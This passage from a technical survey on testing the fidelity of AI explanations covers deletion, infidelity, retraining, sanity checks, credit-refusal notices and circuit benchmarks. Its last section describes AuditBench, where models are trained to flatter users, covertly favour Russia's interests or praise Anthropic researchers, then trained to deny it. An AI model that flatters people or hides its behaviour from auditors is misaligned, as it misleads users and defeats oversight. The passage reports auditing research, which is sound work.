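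Faithfulness correlation is more lenient. The evaluator removes random sets of features, adds up the attributions in each set, and calculates the Pearson correlation between these sums and the falls in output. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 random sets per image, each containing about 5% of the image's values. Doubling every attribution leaves the correlation unchanged, whereas doubling A raises its infidelity from 45.5 to 917. On the bank's formula, the correlation is nearly the same for both explanations, whether the evaluator removes features singly or in pairs:

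| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in deletion (higher is better) | 56.7 | 53.3 | A |
| Comprehensiveness, top two (higher is better) | 60 | 50 | A |
| Sufficiency, top two (lower is better) | 10 | 20 | A |
| Infidelity (lower is better) | 45.5 | 18 | B |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.954 | 0.958 | B, barely |

Some papers call each of the five measures fidelity or faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

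### Out-of-distribution inputs and the baseline value

The bank's formula works equally well with any combination of zeros and ones, but a photograph with pixels removed is an out-of-distribution input. As with the grey square over the beak, the network's output may change because of the damage as well as the missing information.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how strongly a network can react to damaged images. Their network classified 76.68% of intact photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information needed, so the original network's accuracy fell largely because the images looked unfamiliar.

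Tabular data has the same problem. Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical features from a census dataset, and 72.86% of the altered records were physically impossible. Most people have no capital gains and no capital losses, so symmetrical noise makes each value negative half the time, and at least one of them negative three-quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, with 73.20% of records impossible.

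Results also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces removed pixels. Black replacement pixels remove very little from an image of a black cat, while white ones change it completely. Stassin and colleagues scored the same explainers with black, white and two kinds of random replacement pixels, then compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. A measure that removes whole patches gave similar rankings for every baseline, with correlations above 0.85. For single-pixel deletion, some correlations were below 0.2, so changing the baseline could produce an almost unrelated ranking. They recommend reporting results for several baselines.

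An evaluation baseline can also favour an explainer that uses the same baseline. Integrated Gradients often starts from a black image, so *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* fills removed pixels with the dataset's average colour instead. How an evaluator groups the pixels also affects the result. In *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026), revealing an image through nested patches raised the total measured response by roughly 80%, but little of the increase was evidence for the model's output.

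### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' solution is ROAR (remove and retrain). The evaluator runs an explainer on every training and test image and replaces the pixels it ranks highest with the average colour. The evaluator then trains a new network on the damaged training images and measures its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network was trained on images with the same kind of damage, a large fall in accuracy means that the removed pixels contained information that the remaining pixels could not replace.

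Hooker and colleagues tested 18 explainers on three image datasets. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and often worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. The researchers trained five networks on each damaged dataset, about 2,700 in total.

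ROAR tests a different model from the one the explainer described. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. If accuracy doesn't fall, the explanation may still be right, because the new network can learn to use a redundant feature that the original ignored. In the lending example, a network retrained without incomes would learn to use postcodes and still make the same decision for about 98% of applicants. ROAR would then give a low score to an explainer that correctly named income.

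Hooker and colleagues support retraining with an artificial example that also shows this difference. All 16 features contain the same random noise, and four also contain the signal that determines the label. They removed the 12 noise-only features first, an order they considered the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until they began removing the four informative features.

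They concluded that the test without retraining was misleading, but the early fall in accuracy correctly showed that the original model relied on the 12 noise-only features. These features are suppressors, like the blank sample in the blood-sugar example, because the model can use them to cancel the noise in the other four. The level curve was also correct, since it showed that the data contained enough information without them.

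The shape of the removed area can also reveal the label. If an explainer marks a bird exactly, the damaged image contains a bird-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise the hole. Its accuracy then stays high, so the explainer scores poorly even though its explanation is accurate.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found another way to change the score: processing finished heatmaps without using the model or the data. This cannot add information about the model, yet it often improved the ROAR scores. They attribute the improvement to a bias towards blurry maps. A likely reason for the bias is that a network can predict scattered missing pixels from their neighbours more easily than it can predict the contents of a large missing patch. The bias may have contributed to the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, according to Hooker and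 colleagues, appeared to remove whole objects. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in ROAD, a variant that fills in missing pixels from their surroundings and needs no retraining.

### Fine-tuning and constrained removal

F-Fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues propose, stays closer to the original model. The evaluator fine-tunes a copy of that model on inputs with random parts missing, so the copy learns to handle gaps but not which parts any explainer considers important. The evaluator can therefore use the same copy for all explainers. The evaluator then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest, but never a larger share of the input than the maximum removed in fine-tuning. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, the fine-tuning removed up to 10% of them, and the explanation marks 400 as important. The evaluator removes at most 100 of those 400.

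To test the method, Zheng and colleagues took explanations from an established explainer and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each with noise. Explanations with less noise should rank higher. The table shows the correlation between this expected order and the ranking each measure gives when important features are removed. The correlations are converted so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity is an earlier method that removes a random selection of the important features without fine-tuning.

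| Images and explainer | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

F-Fidelity did best or tied for best in every row. ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM explanations on CIFAR-100 in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. When the measures kept the important features and removed the rest, all four ranked the image explanations correctly. On a dataset of short film reviews, plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity. Much of F-Fidelity's advantage on images came from removing fewer features at random, since R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four rows.

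F-Fidelity also has weaknesses. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so the evaluator should at least check that the fine-tuned copy gives the same outputs as the original on intact inputs. Removing only part of the explanation may have little effect if the rest contains the same information. Fine-tuning removes pixels at random, but an explanation's top pixels may be clustered together, so removing them can still produce an image unlike those the model was trained on.

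Developers can avoid needing a second model by training the original to handle removed words before deployment. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a text model to accept any combination of masked words, then uses a statistical test to check that the masked texts are not out-of-distribution. The evaluator can then test the same model that people use. This doesn't help an auditor who receives a finished model without such training.

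Another approach leaves the model unchanged and fills the gaps with realistic content. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the removed area. The result depends on the generator as well as the explainer. The method is also unusable for some models, such as the detectors of AI-generated images studied in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026), because repainting part of a photograph would add the same traces that those models detect.

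For tables, the equivalent is to draw the missing value from its distribution given the remaining features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that this distribution is difficult to estimate when there are many features. Realistic replacements can also hide which features the model uses. If the evaluator replaces the income of a low earner in the north of the city with one drawn from other people in the north, the new income will be below 30,000 in 99% of cases. The network's decision will almost never change, so income will look unimportant even though it is the only feature the network uses.

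### Scrambling the model's weights

The parameter randomisation test changes the model and keeps the input the same. If an explainer returns (50, 11, 9, 0) for the bank's formula and still returns the same values after the weights change to 0, 20, 10 and 40, it isn't describing the formula. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to image networks. They replaced the learned weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact.

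The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, failed because their heatmaps stayed nearly the same even when every layer was random. These heatmaps also resembled the output of an edge detector.

A bird remained visible in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of the model's layers. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps stayed high when they compared absolute values, but when they kept the signs it fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. Both methods multiply gradients by the input's pixel values, or by their difference from a baseline, so the image stays visible whatever the weights are, and a developer who only looked at the heatmaps would miss the change.

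They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forced the networks to memorise the training images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Later work questioned whether a failure proves that an explainer ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can decide the result. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so the correct heatmap may highlight the digit for both a trained network and a random one. They built tasks in which the two heatmaps should differ. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both halves for the random network but only the espresso for the trained one. This shows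 that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned, although the researchers only compared example heatmaps by eye.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the randomization test to rank explainers. Guided backpropagation did badly on it but clearly outperformed the plain gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients in a test that replaced parts of images with blurred copies. They give two reasons for the conflicting results.

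One problem is that noise improves the score. The test often uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, and two unrelated noise patterns have almost no similarity. An explainer that returned fresh random numbers each time would therefore get an excellent score. Stassin and colleagues confirmed this with their random map, which ranked well on the test although it contained no information about the model.

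A faithful explanation should stay partly the same when a network's top layers are randomised, because the lower layers remain intact. If those lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may hardly affect the output. Binder and colleagues found that the class scores of one such network remained strongly correlated after they randomised a layer, so a faithful heatmap should not have changed much.

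The measure of similarity can also reverse the result. After full randomisation of a medical-image network in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one type of heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which looks like a clear failure, but shared only 10.9% of its top tenth of patches with the original, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity even when their peaks are in different places. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomisation test only to supplement other measures.

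The test is fairer if the evaluator measures how much the model's outputs change at each stage as well as how much the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same while the outputs change completely is suspicious, particularly on images with several objects. Dembinsky and colleagues also describe a test that keeps the outputs fixed. The evaluator adds a constant to every input and adjusts the network to cancel it. If the explanation changes anyway, the explainer depends on something that doesn't affect the model's behaviour.

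## Testing fidelity scores and choosing between them

The explainer with the best fidelity score may be the one that benefits most from the score's faults. To test a score, researchers apply it to explanations whose quality they already know. A perfect explanation should get the best possible value, a random one should come last, and explanations with a lot of added noise should rank below those with a little. Repeating the measurement should also give the same ranking. Zheng and colleagues used explanations with known amounts of noise to test F-Fidelity. Other researchers have run the remaining checks on the most widely used scores, with mostly poor results.

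### Whether a score gives consistent results

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrowed its checks from psychological testing. A psychological test is reliable if it gives consistent results and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is necessary for validity but does not guarantee it.

They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and explained its output for 10,000 test images with four explainers. They added an edge detector as a dummy fifth explainer. They scored the heatmaps with the deletion test and with a reversed version that removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so the output should fall slowly if the heatmap is good. A third score, often called the faithfulness estimate, is the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in output when only that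 pixel changes. They ran every test twice, replacing pixels first with the average colour and then with random colours.

Tomsett and colleagues treated each image as a judge that ranks the explainers, and measured how well the judges agreed using Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Identical rankings on every image give a value of 1, and random rankings give 0. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for deletion of 100 pixels using the average colour. It was 0.37 without the edge detector, which raised the agreement by ranking low on most images. The faithfulness estimate never got above 0.18.

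When alpha is low, an explainer's average score is a poor predictor of how it will rank on the next image. The score isn't necessarily wrong, because one explainer may really be better on frogs and another on ships.

Other results are harder to excuse. Under ordinary deletion, Gradient×Input scored best when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, and SHAP scored best when they were replaced with random colours. Removing the lowest-ranked pixels first roughly reversed the ranking of explainers. The edge detector, which doesn't use the network, then scored best and Gradient×Input scored worst.

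Tomsett and colleagues give two reasons for the reversal. First, an edge detector ranks flat areas such as sky lowest, and painting over sky with the average colour removes little information. Second, Gradient×Input and SHAP mark some pixels as evidence against the network's answer, and the reversed test removes those pixels first. If the explanation is right, removing them should raise the output, but on 59% of the images the network was already more than 99% confident, so the output had almost no room to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or less, both explainers did better than a random ranking. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network, and they present the result as proof that fidelity scores can be unreliable, not that they always are.

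Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, turned similar checks into a procedure called MetaQuantus, which rates a fidelity score on a scale from 0 to 1. It adds noise to the image or to the network's weights, reruns the explainer and recalculates the score. If the noise is too weak to change the predicted label, the score's values and its ranking of explainers should stay the same. If the noise is strong enough to change the label, the values should be clearly different from the originals, and worse. The rating is the average of the results of these four tests.

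On ImageNet photographs, Hedström and colleagues rated ten measures of explanation quality, two of which measure fidelity. Pixel flipping, a form of deletion, got the highest rating of the ten (0.698), and faithfulness correlation got the lowest (0.480). A useless score that gave each explainer a fixed value would get 0.5, because it would pass both checks with faint noise and fail both with strong noise. Under faint noise, explainers kept their rank on faithfulness correlation only about 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected from shuffling the ranks of three explainers at random. This is probably partly because the measure removes random sets of features, so its value changes from run to run.

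The assumption behind the check with strong noise is doubtful, because an explainer can describe a damaged network as accurately as an intact one. A valid fidelity score would then stay high and lose points for it. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable score need not be valid. In one example from their results, a measure of how widely a heatmap spreads its importance ranked explainers in exactly the same order under faint noise and got a rating of 0.562, higher than that of faithfulness correlation. But the measure is calculated from the heatmap alone, so it can't show whether the heatmap matches the network.

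### Perfect explanations and dummy explanations

Validity tests need explanations of known quality. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, got these from decision trees. They trained one tree on images of simple shapes against a black background and another on the same kinds of shapes against varied textures. Each split in a tree uses a single pixel, so the explanation of an output consists of the pixels used on the way to the leaf. They weighted each pixel by how well its split had sorted the training images, and scored the resulting explanations on 2,000 images from each set.

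| Measure | Value they expected | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation (deletion by patches) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86,300,000 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four measures is reliable enough for real use. They attribute the worse results on textures to out-of-distribution inputs, since blacking out part of a texture changes the image more than blacking out part of a black background.

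The expected values are too strict, however. The explanations list the right pixels, but their weights describe the training data, not each pixel's effect on a particular output. A test near the root can have a large weight because it sorted many training images, even if changing its pixel in this image would lead to a leaf with the same value. A correct measure would then give a correlation below 1. Region perturbation averages the fall in output, so its score cannot exceed 0.5 for an image whose output falls from 0.5 to 0 as pixels are removed. The gap between the two backgrounds is better evidence, because these mismatches affect both columns. Faithfulness correlation lost more than half its value when only the background changed.

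Stassin and colleagues tested whether measures give low ranks to three dummy explanations, which were a random map, a centred blob and an edge filter. They applied 14 measures, six of them fidelity measures, to 2,000 ImageNet photographs with two networks and to 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with a third. No fidelity measure consistently ranked all three dummies low. Pixel flipping and a version that removes patches both gave the random map a good rank on one type of network. One measure, which checks whether the output rises as more important pixels are added, ranked the blob best on one dataset and worst on another.

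The blob's good rank may be partly justified, because a network may well rely on the middle of a photograph. The random map's success can't be justified this way, and probably comes from the damage that scattered missing pixels do to an image. Gradient methods also produce scattered maps, and Stassin and colleagues report that these methods usually beat other explainers on these measures. They therefore recommend using fidelity measures only to compare explainers whose maps look similar.

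The six measures didn't agree with one another either. No pair had a significant rank correlation for every network and dataset. On ImageNet, faithfulness correlation and the faithfulness estimate agreed most closely, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.73 on the two networks, but their agreement was not significant on CIFAR-10.

### The same measure in different toolkits

Most evaluators use a software toolkit instead of programming the measures themselves. Le, Nauta and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, found 17 toolkits containing 86 measures, and checked whether different toolkits give the same result for the same measure. They chose infidelity because it had the most implementations. They explained a network's output for one handwritten digit with three explainers, then scored each explanation with the original code and with three toolkits, using the default settings.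 Lower infidelity is better.

| Implementation | Integrated Gradients | GradientSHAP | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |

The value for Integrated Gradients is about 20,000 times larger in Quantus than in the original code. Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the toolkits' default perturbations. Dividing by a constant would not make the results comparable, because the plain gradient is 29% worse than Integrated Gradients in Captum and 216 times worse in Quantus.

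The three explainers rank in the same order every time, which is reassuring, but the evidence comes from a single image. Le and colleagues advise against comparing values across toolkits and ask researchers to report the toolkit's version and settings, without which a published infidelity of 5 can't be interpreted.

### Whether the measures test the same claim

Better methods could reduce the errors caused by noise, damaged images and default settings. Shanklin and colleagues argue that even then, much of the disagreement between fidelity measures would remain, because the measures test different claims.

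They split each measure into three parts: the altered inputs it compares with the original, the model response that counts in the explanation's favour, and how it combines the results. They rewrote eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Five of the eight are shown here.

| Measure | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
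| Infidelity | input with perturbations subtracted | output changes by the predicted amount | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | larger falls for sets with larger attributions | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | selected features removed | output falls | single comparison |
| Deletion by patches | top-ranked patches removed, in growing sets | output falls | average |
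| Sufficiency | only the selected features kept | output stays high | single comparison |

Comprehensiveness and deletion differ only in the inputs they compare. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also differ in the response they reward.

Their proof that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict uses a small model with four features, each either present or absent. With all four present, the output is 20. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which one it is. With only two features left, the output is:

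| Features kept | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

They compare three explanations. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation selects its two highest-ranked features.

| Attributions | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
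| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The attributions (12, 3, 2, 1) have an infidelity of 0 because they exactly predict the effect of every single removal. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, far below 20. Removing features 3 and 4 has the largest joint effect, even though their separate effects are the smallest.

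These results involve no sampling and no strange inputs, so a more precise measurement would produce the same conflict. Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations. A list of selected words could mean that those words were necessary for the model's prediction or that they were sufficient for it. An attribution could be meant to predict what happens when a feature changes, to rank the features, or to select the top few. Sarpong and Commey make a similar argument about explainers, whose results depend on choices such as the baseline value, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting those choices.

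### Measurement error or different claims

Many researchers treat the disagreement as a problem that better scores would solve. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues call for new fidelity measures, and *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) introduces some, along with a reliability check based on psychological testing.

There is good evidence that fidelity scores contain measurement error. When Tomsett and colleagues changed only the replacement colour in the deletion test, the correlation between the two sets of scores was between 0.57 and 0.77, depending on the explainer, even though both versions tested the same claim, that removing the highlighted pixels lowers the output. When a random map scores better than real explainers, that is also an error, however the map is interpreted. Better methods help. Zheng and colleagues ranked their noisy explanations more accurately by fine-tuning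 the model and removing fewer pixels.

The four-feature model proves that different claims can also cause disagreement, but it was built to produce this disagreement and doesn't show how often it happens in practice. Tomsett and colleagues' results suggest that it is common. The faithfulness estimate changes one pixel at a time, while deletion accumulates changes. The correlation between them was between 0.00 and 0.34, much lower than the correlation between two versions of deletion. Some of the gap must be noise, since the faithfulness estimate used only 100 pixels per image.

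Both views are partly right, and an evaluator can often tell which applies. Disagreement between two versions of one measure is error if it comes from the random seed, the sample size or the toolkit's defaults. If two measures still disagree on a simple formula, where every altered input is legitimate and every calculation exact, they are testing different claims. The baseline value is a borderline case, as Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge. For a photograph, a black or grey baseline is usually just a crude way to remove information, but for a loan applicant, the choice of baseline can change which question the evaluator is asking.

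### The reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their analysis to a case where the law requires an accurate explanation. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the rules, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

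The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons. For example, the official interpretation allows a lender to name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates these notices, stated that the duty applies fully to complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation still apply.

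The notices are meant to make it harder for lenders to discriminate, because they must state their reasons, and to let applicants correct errors in their records or improve their next application.

In 2022, Nair and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select the reasons, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. Their procedure groups related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, using the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability that rises as default becomes more likely. Shapley values divide the difference in log-odds among the factors, and the notice names the factors with the largest shares.

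Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure always selects the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation, so that score could not serve as an independent check on the procedure. The result also shows which choices the bank would need to defend. They examine two of these choices.

The choice of reference profile depends largely on the purpose of the notice. A lender sends a notice to explain why it refused an applicant instead of approving them, so the reference should be someone who only just qualified. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to the log-odds for each missing year of credit history and 0.3 for every ten percentage points of available credit used. An applicant has two years of history and uses 60% of their credit.

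| Reference profile | Share for short history | Share for credit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Just qualified: 2.5 years, 35% | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Excellent: 15 years, 20% | 1.30 | 1.20 |

When a rejected applicant is compared with an excellent profile, the main reason for the rejection is a short credit history, which the applicant can't fix for years. History hardly matters in a comparison with someone who barely qualified, and the applicant should instead pay down some debt. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows a reference profile near the approval threshold, but their illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

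There is no settled way to treat factors that act together. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds, but only when both are present. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley shares are 2 each for history and credit use, 3 for late payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the credit use figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

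Ranking the factors by the effect of correcting each one alone isn't a satisfactory replacement. It would name history and credit use, although correcting both achieves no more than correcting one:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley shares | Fall in log-odds if both are corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments and inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Short history and credit use | 4 | 4 |
| Late payments and credit use | 5 | 7 |

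Someone able to correct two factors would gain most from correcting the last pair, which neither ranking selects. Shanklin and colleagues add a case where ranking factors by single corrections does worse. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting only one changes nothing, so this ranking would give neither factor any importance.

The rules don't define "principal" precisely enough to decide between these notices. Shapley shares avoid counting the same 4 points twice, while single corrections are better at pointing applicants to an error worth fixing. A lender has to choose and justify the choice. An auditor can still check whether correcting any unnamed factor would lower the log-odds by more than correcting a named one. In the example, this check would flag the bank's notice.

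### Choosing a measure

The credit case suggests a way to choose a fidelity measure. Before running any explainer, the evaluator writes down the claim that people will use the explanation to make, specifically enough that it could be shown to be false. They then pick the measure that would reveal a false claim.

| Claim | Result that would count against it | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Changing this feature will change the output by about this amount | the actual change is different | infidelity, using changes of that size |
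| The model needed these features | the output stays high without them | comprehensiveness |
| These features were enough for the output | the output falls when only they remain | sufficiency |
| Nothing outside this list mattered | changing the other features moves the output | prediction gap on the other features |
| This simple rule makes the same decisions as the model | the two disagree on real cases | surrogate agreement |

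Suppose a hospital worries that a network detects pneumonia from a label that one of the scanners prints on its X-rays. A heatmap highlights the lungs, and a doctor takes it to mean that the network ignored the label. The heatmap could get an excellent score on both deletion and comprehensiveness, because removing the lungs would lower the output whether or not the network also used the label. The doctor's claim is about the label, which the heatmap leaves dark, so the evaluator should change the label, for example by swapping in one from another scanner, and see whether the output changes.

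Vague claims need rewording before anyone can test them. "Income was important" could mean that a higher income would have led to approval, or that income accounted for a large share of the score. If an applicant has both a low income and a past default, income could account for a large share of the score even though a higher income would not have led to approval.

After choosing a measure, the evaluator should test it on the model being explained. A random explanation should score badly, and adding more noise to a real explanation should make its score steadily worse. The ranking of explainers should also stay the same in a second run and with a different but equally reasonable baseline value. If the ranking changes, the measure can't separate those explainers, and the evaluator should report a tie.

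The order of these steps matters because fidelity measures often disagree. A developer who tries six measures can usually find one on which their own explainer scores best, then argue that the claim it tests is the one that matters. This is much harder to do if the developer chooses the claim and the measure in advance and publishes both with the toolkit version and settings.

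## Testing explanations of language models

A language model predicts how a text continues. Most are transformers, which combine attention layers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLPs process each position separately. An explanation of a language model can be an attribution over the words of the prompt, a circuit (the set of internal components that carries out a task), or a text, which the model often writes itself.

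Testing attributions over words requires few new measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies infidelity and deletion to prompts for six models. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masks the highest-ranked words in prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The other methods it tests did much worse on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. Masking a few of them leaves plenty of evidence for the same answer.

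Reference explanations for words are easy to get wrong. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) takes its labels from two other language models and keeps the words that both selected. Like human annotations, these labels show which words look relevant, but the model being explained may have used different words.

### Programs compiled into transformers

Circuits are harder to check because nobody knows in advance which components a trained model uses for a task. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, avoided this problem by constructing a model without training it. Their compiler, also called Tracr, turns a short program into transformer weights. The program must be written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention layers and MLPs.

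One test program computes, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx" the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the model compiled from this program, the first MLP marks every "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, and the second attention layer averages the marks up to each position. The architecture also requires an attention layer at the start and an MLP at the end, which do nothing here. The correct explanation is therefore the first MLP feeding the second attention layer, and including either idle layer is an error.

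Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled models look very different from trained ones, since most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. A method could do well on compiled models just by finding the nonzero parts.

### Small transformers trained to contain a circuit

Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to run such programs. InterpBench contains 86 models, 85 based on Tracr programs and one based on a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

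To train the new model, the researchers run it on one input, but replace the activity of one component with what it would have been on a second input. They do the same to the matching component of the compiled model, and train the new model until both give the same output. Components outside the intended circuit still affected the output, so Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in output when they replaced the activity of one of those components. They trained their 16 main models until, for every validation input, the outputs matched and replacing activity outside the circuit didn't change the output.

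Each method's score is an area under the curve that measures how well the connections it selects match those in the known circuit. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits that people had worked out by hand found the two about equally good. Edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of connections from gradients, did poorly, but a version based on Integrated Gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

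The benchmark may partly explain the gradient methods' weak results. Gupta and colleagues found that their models had very small gradients, possibly because the team had trained the models to perfection. Which components belong to the known circuit also depends on how an evaluator removes them. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their activity with an average, but some had an effect when the researchers used zeros instead. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but add that zeros are widely considered an unreliable replacement.

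When the true circuit is unknown, evaluators usually keep the selected components, disable the rest and check whether the model still does the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of the selected components. Doing so can make a circuit look better than it is, because the components may use connections that the method never identified.

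Each InterpBench model runs a single small algorithm. Gupta and colleagues argue that methods that fail even on these models won't work on large ones. As with additive models, this argument applies only to methods that fail, and it is weaker for gradient-based methods because the gradients are small. For real-world transformers, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) finds no established way to obtain provably correct circuits.

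### Larger models trained to have a hidden behaviour

Nobody can write out the whole program of a large model, but researchers can train a model to behave in a particular way, then test whether an explanation method reveals that behaviour. They call the trained model a model organism. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes 56 model organisms made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

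For each behaviour, they trained some models on conversations that display it and others on documents that describe it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour. All 56 models showed their behaviour more often than the original Llama did.

Sheshadri and colleagues scored the explanation methods by how much each helped an investigator, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5. The investigator chatted with the model being studied, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any guess was right. They ran this process 16 times for each model and tool.

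With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which didn't use the model's internals, raised this to 58.0% by generating many different openings for the model to continue as plain text.

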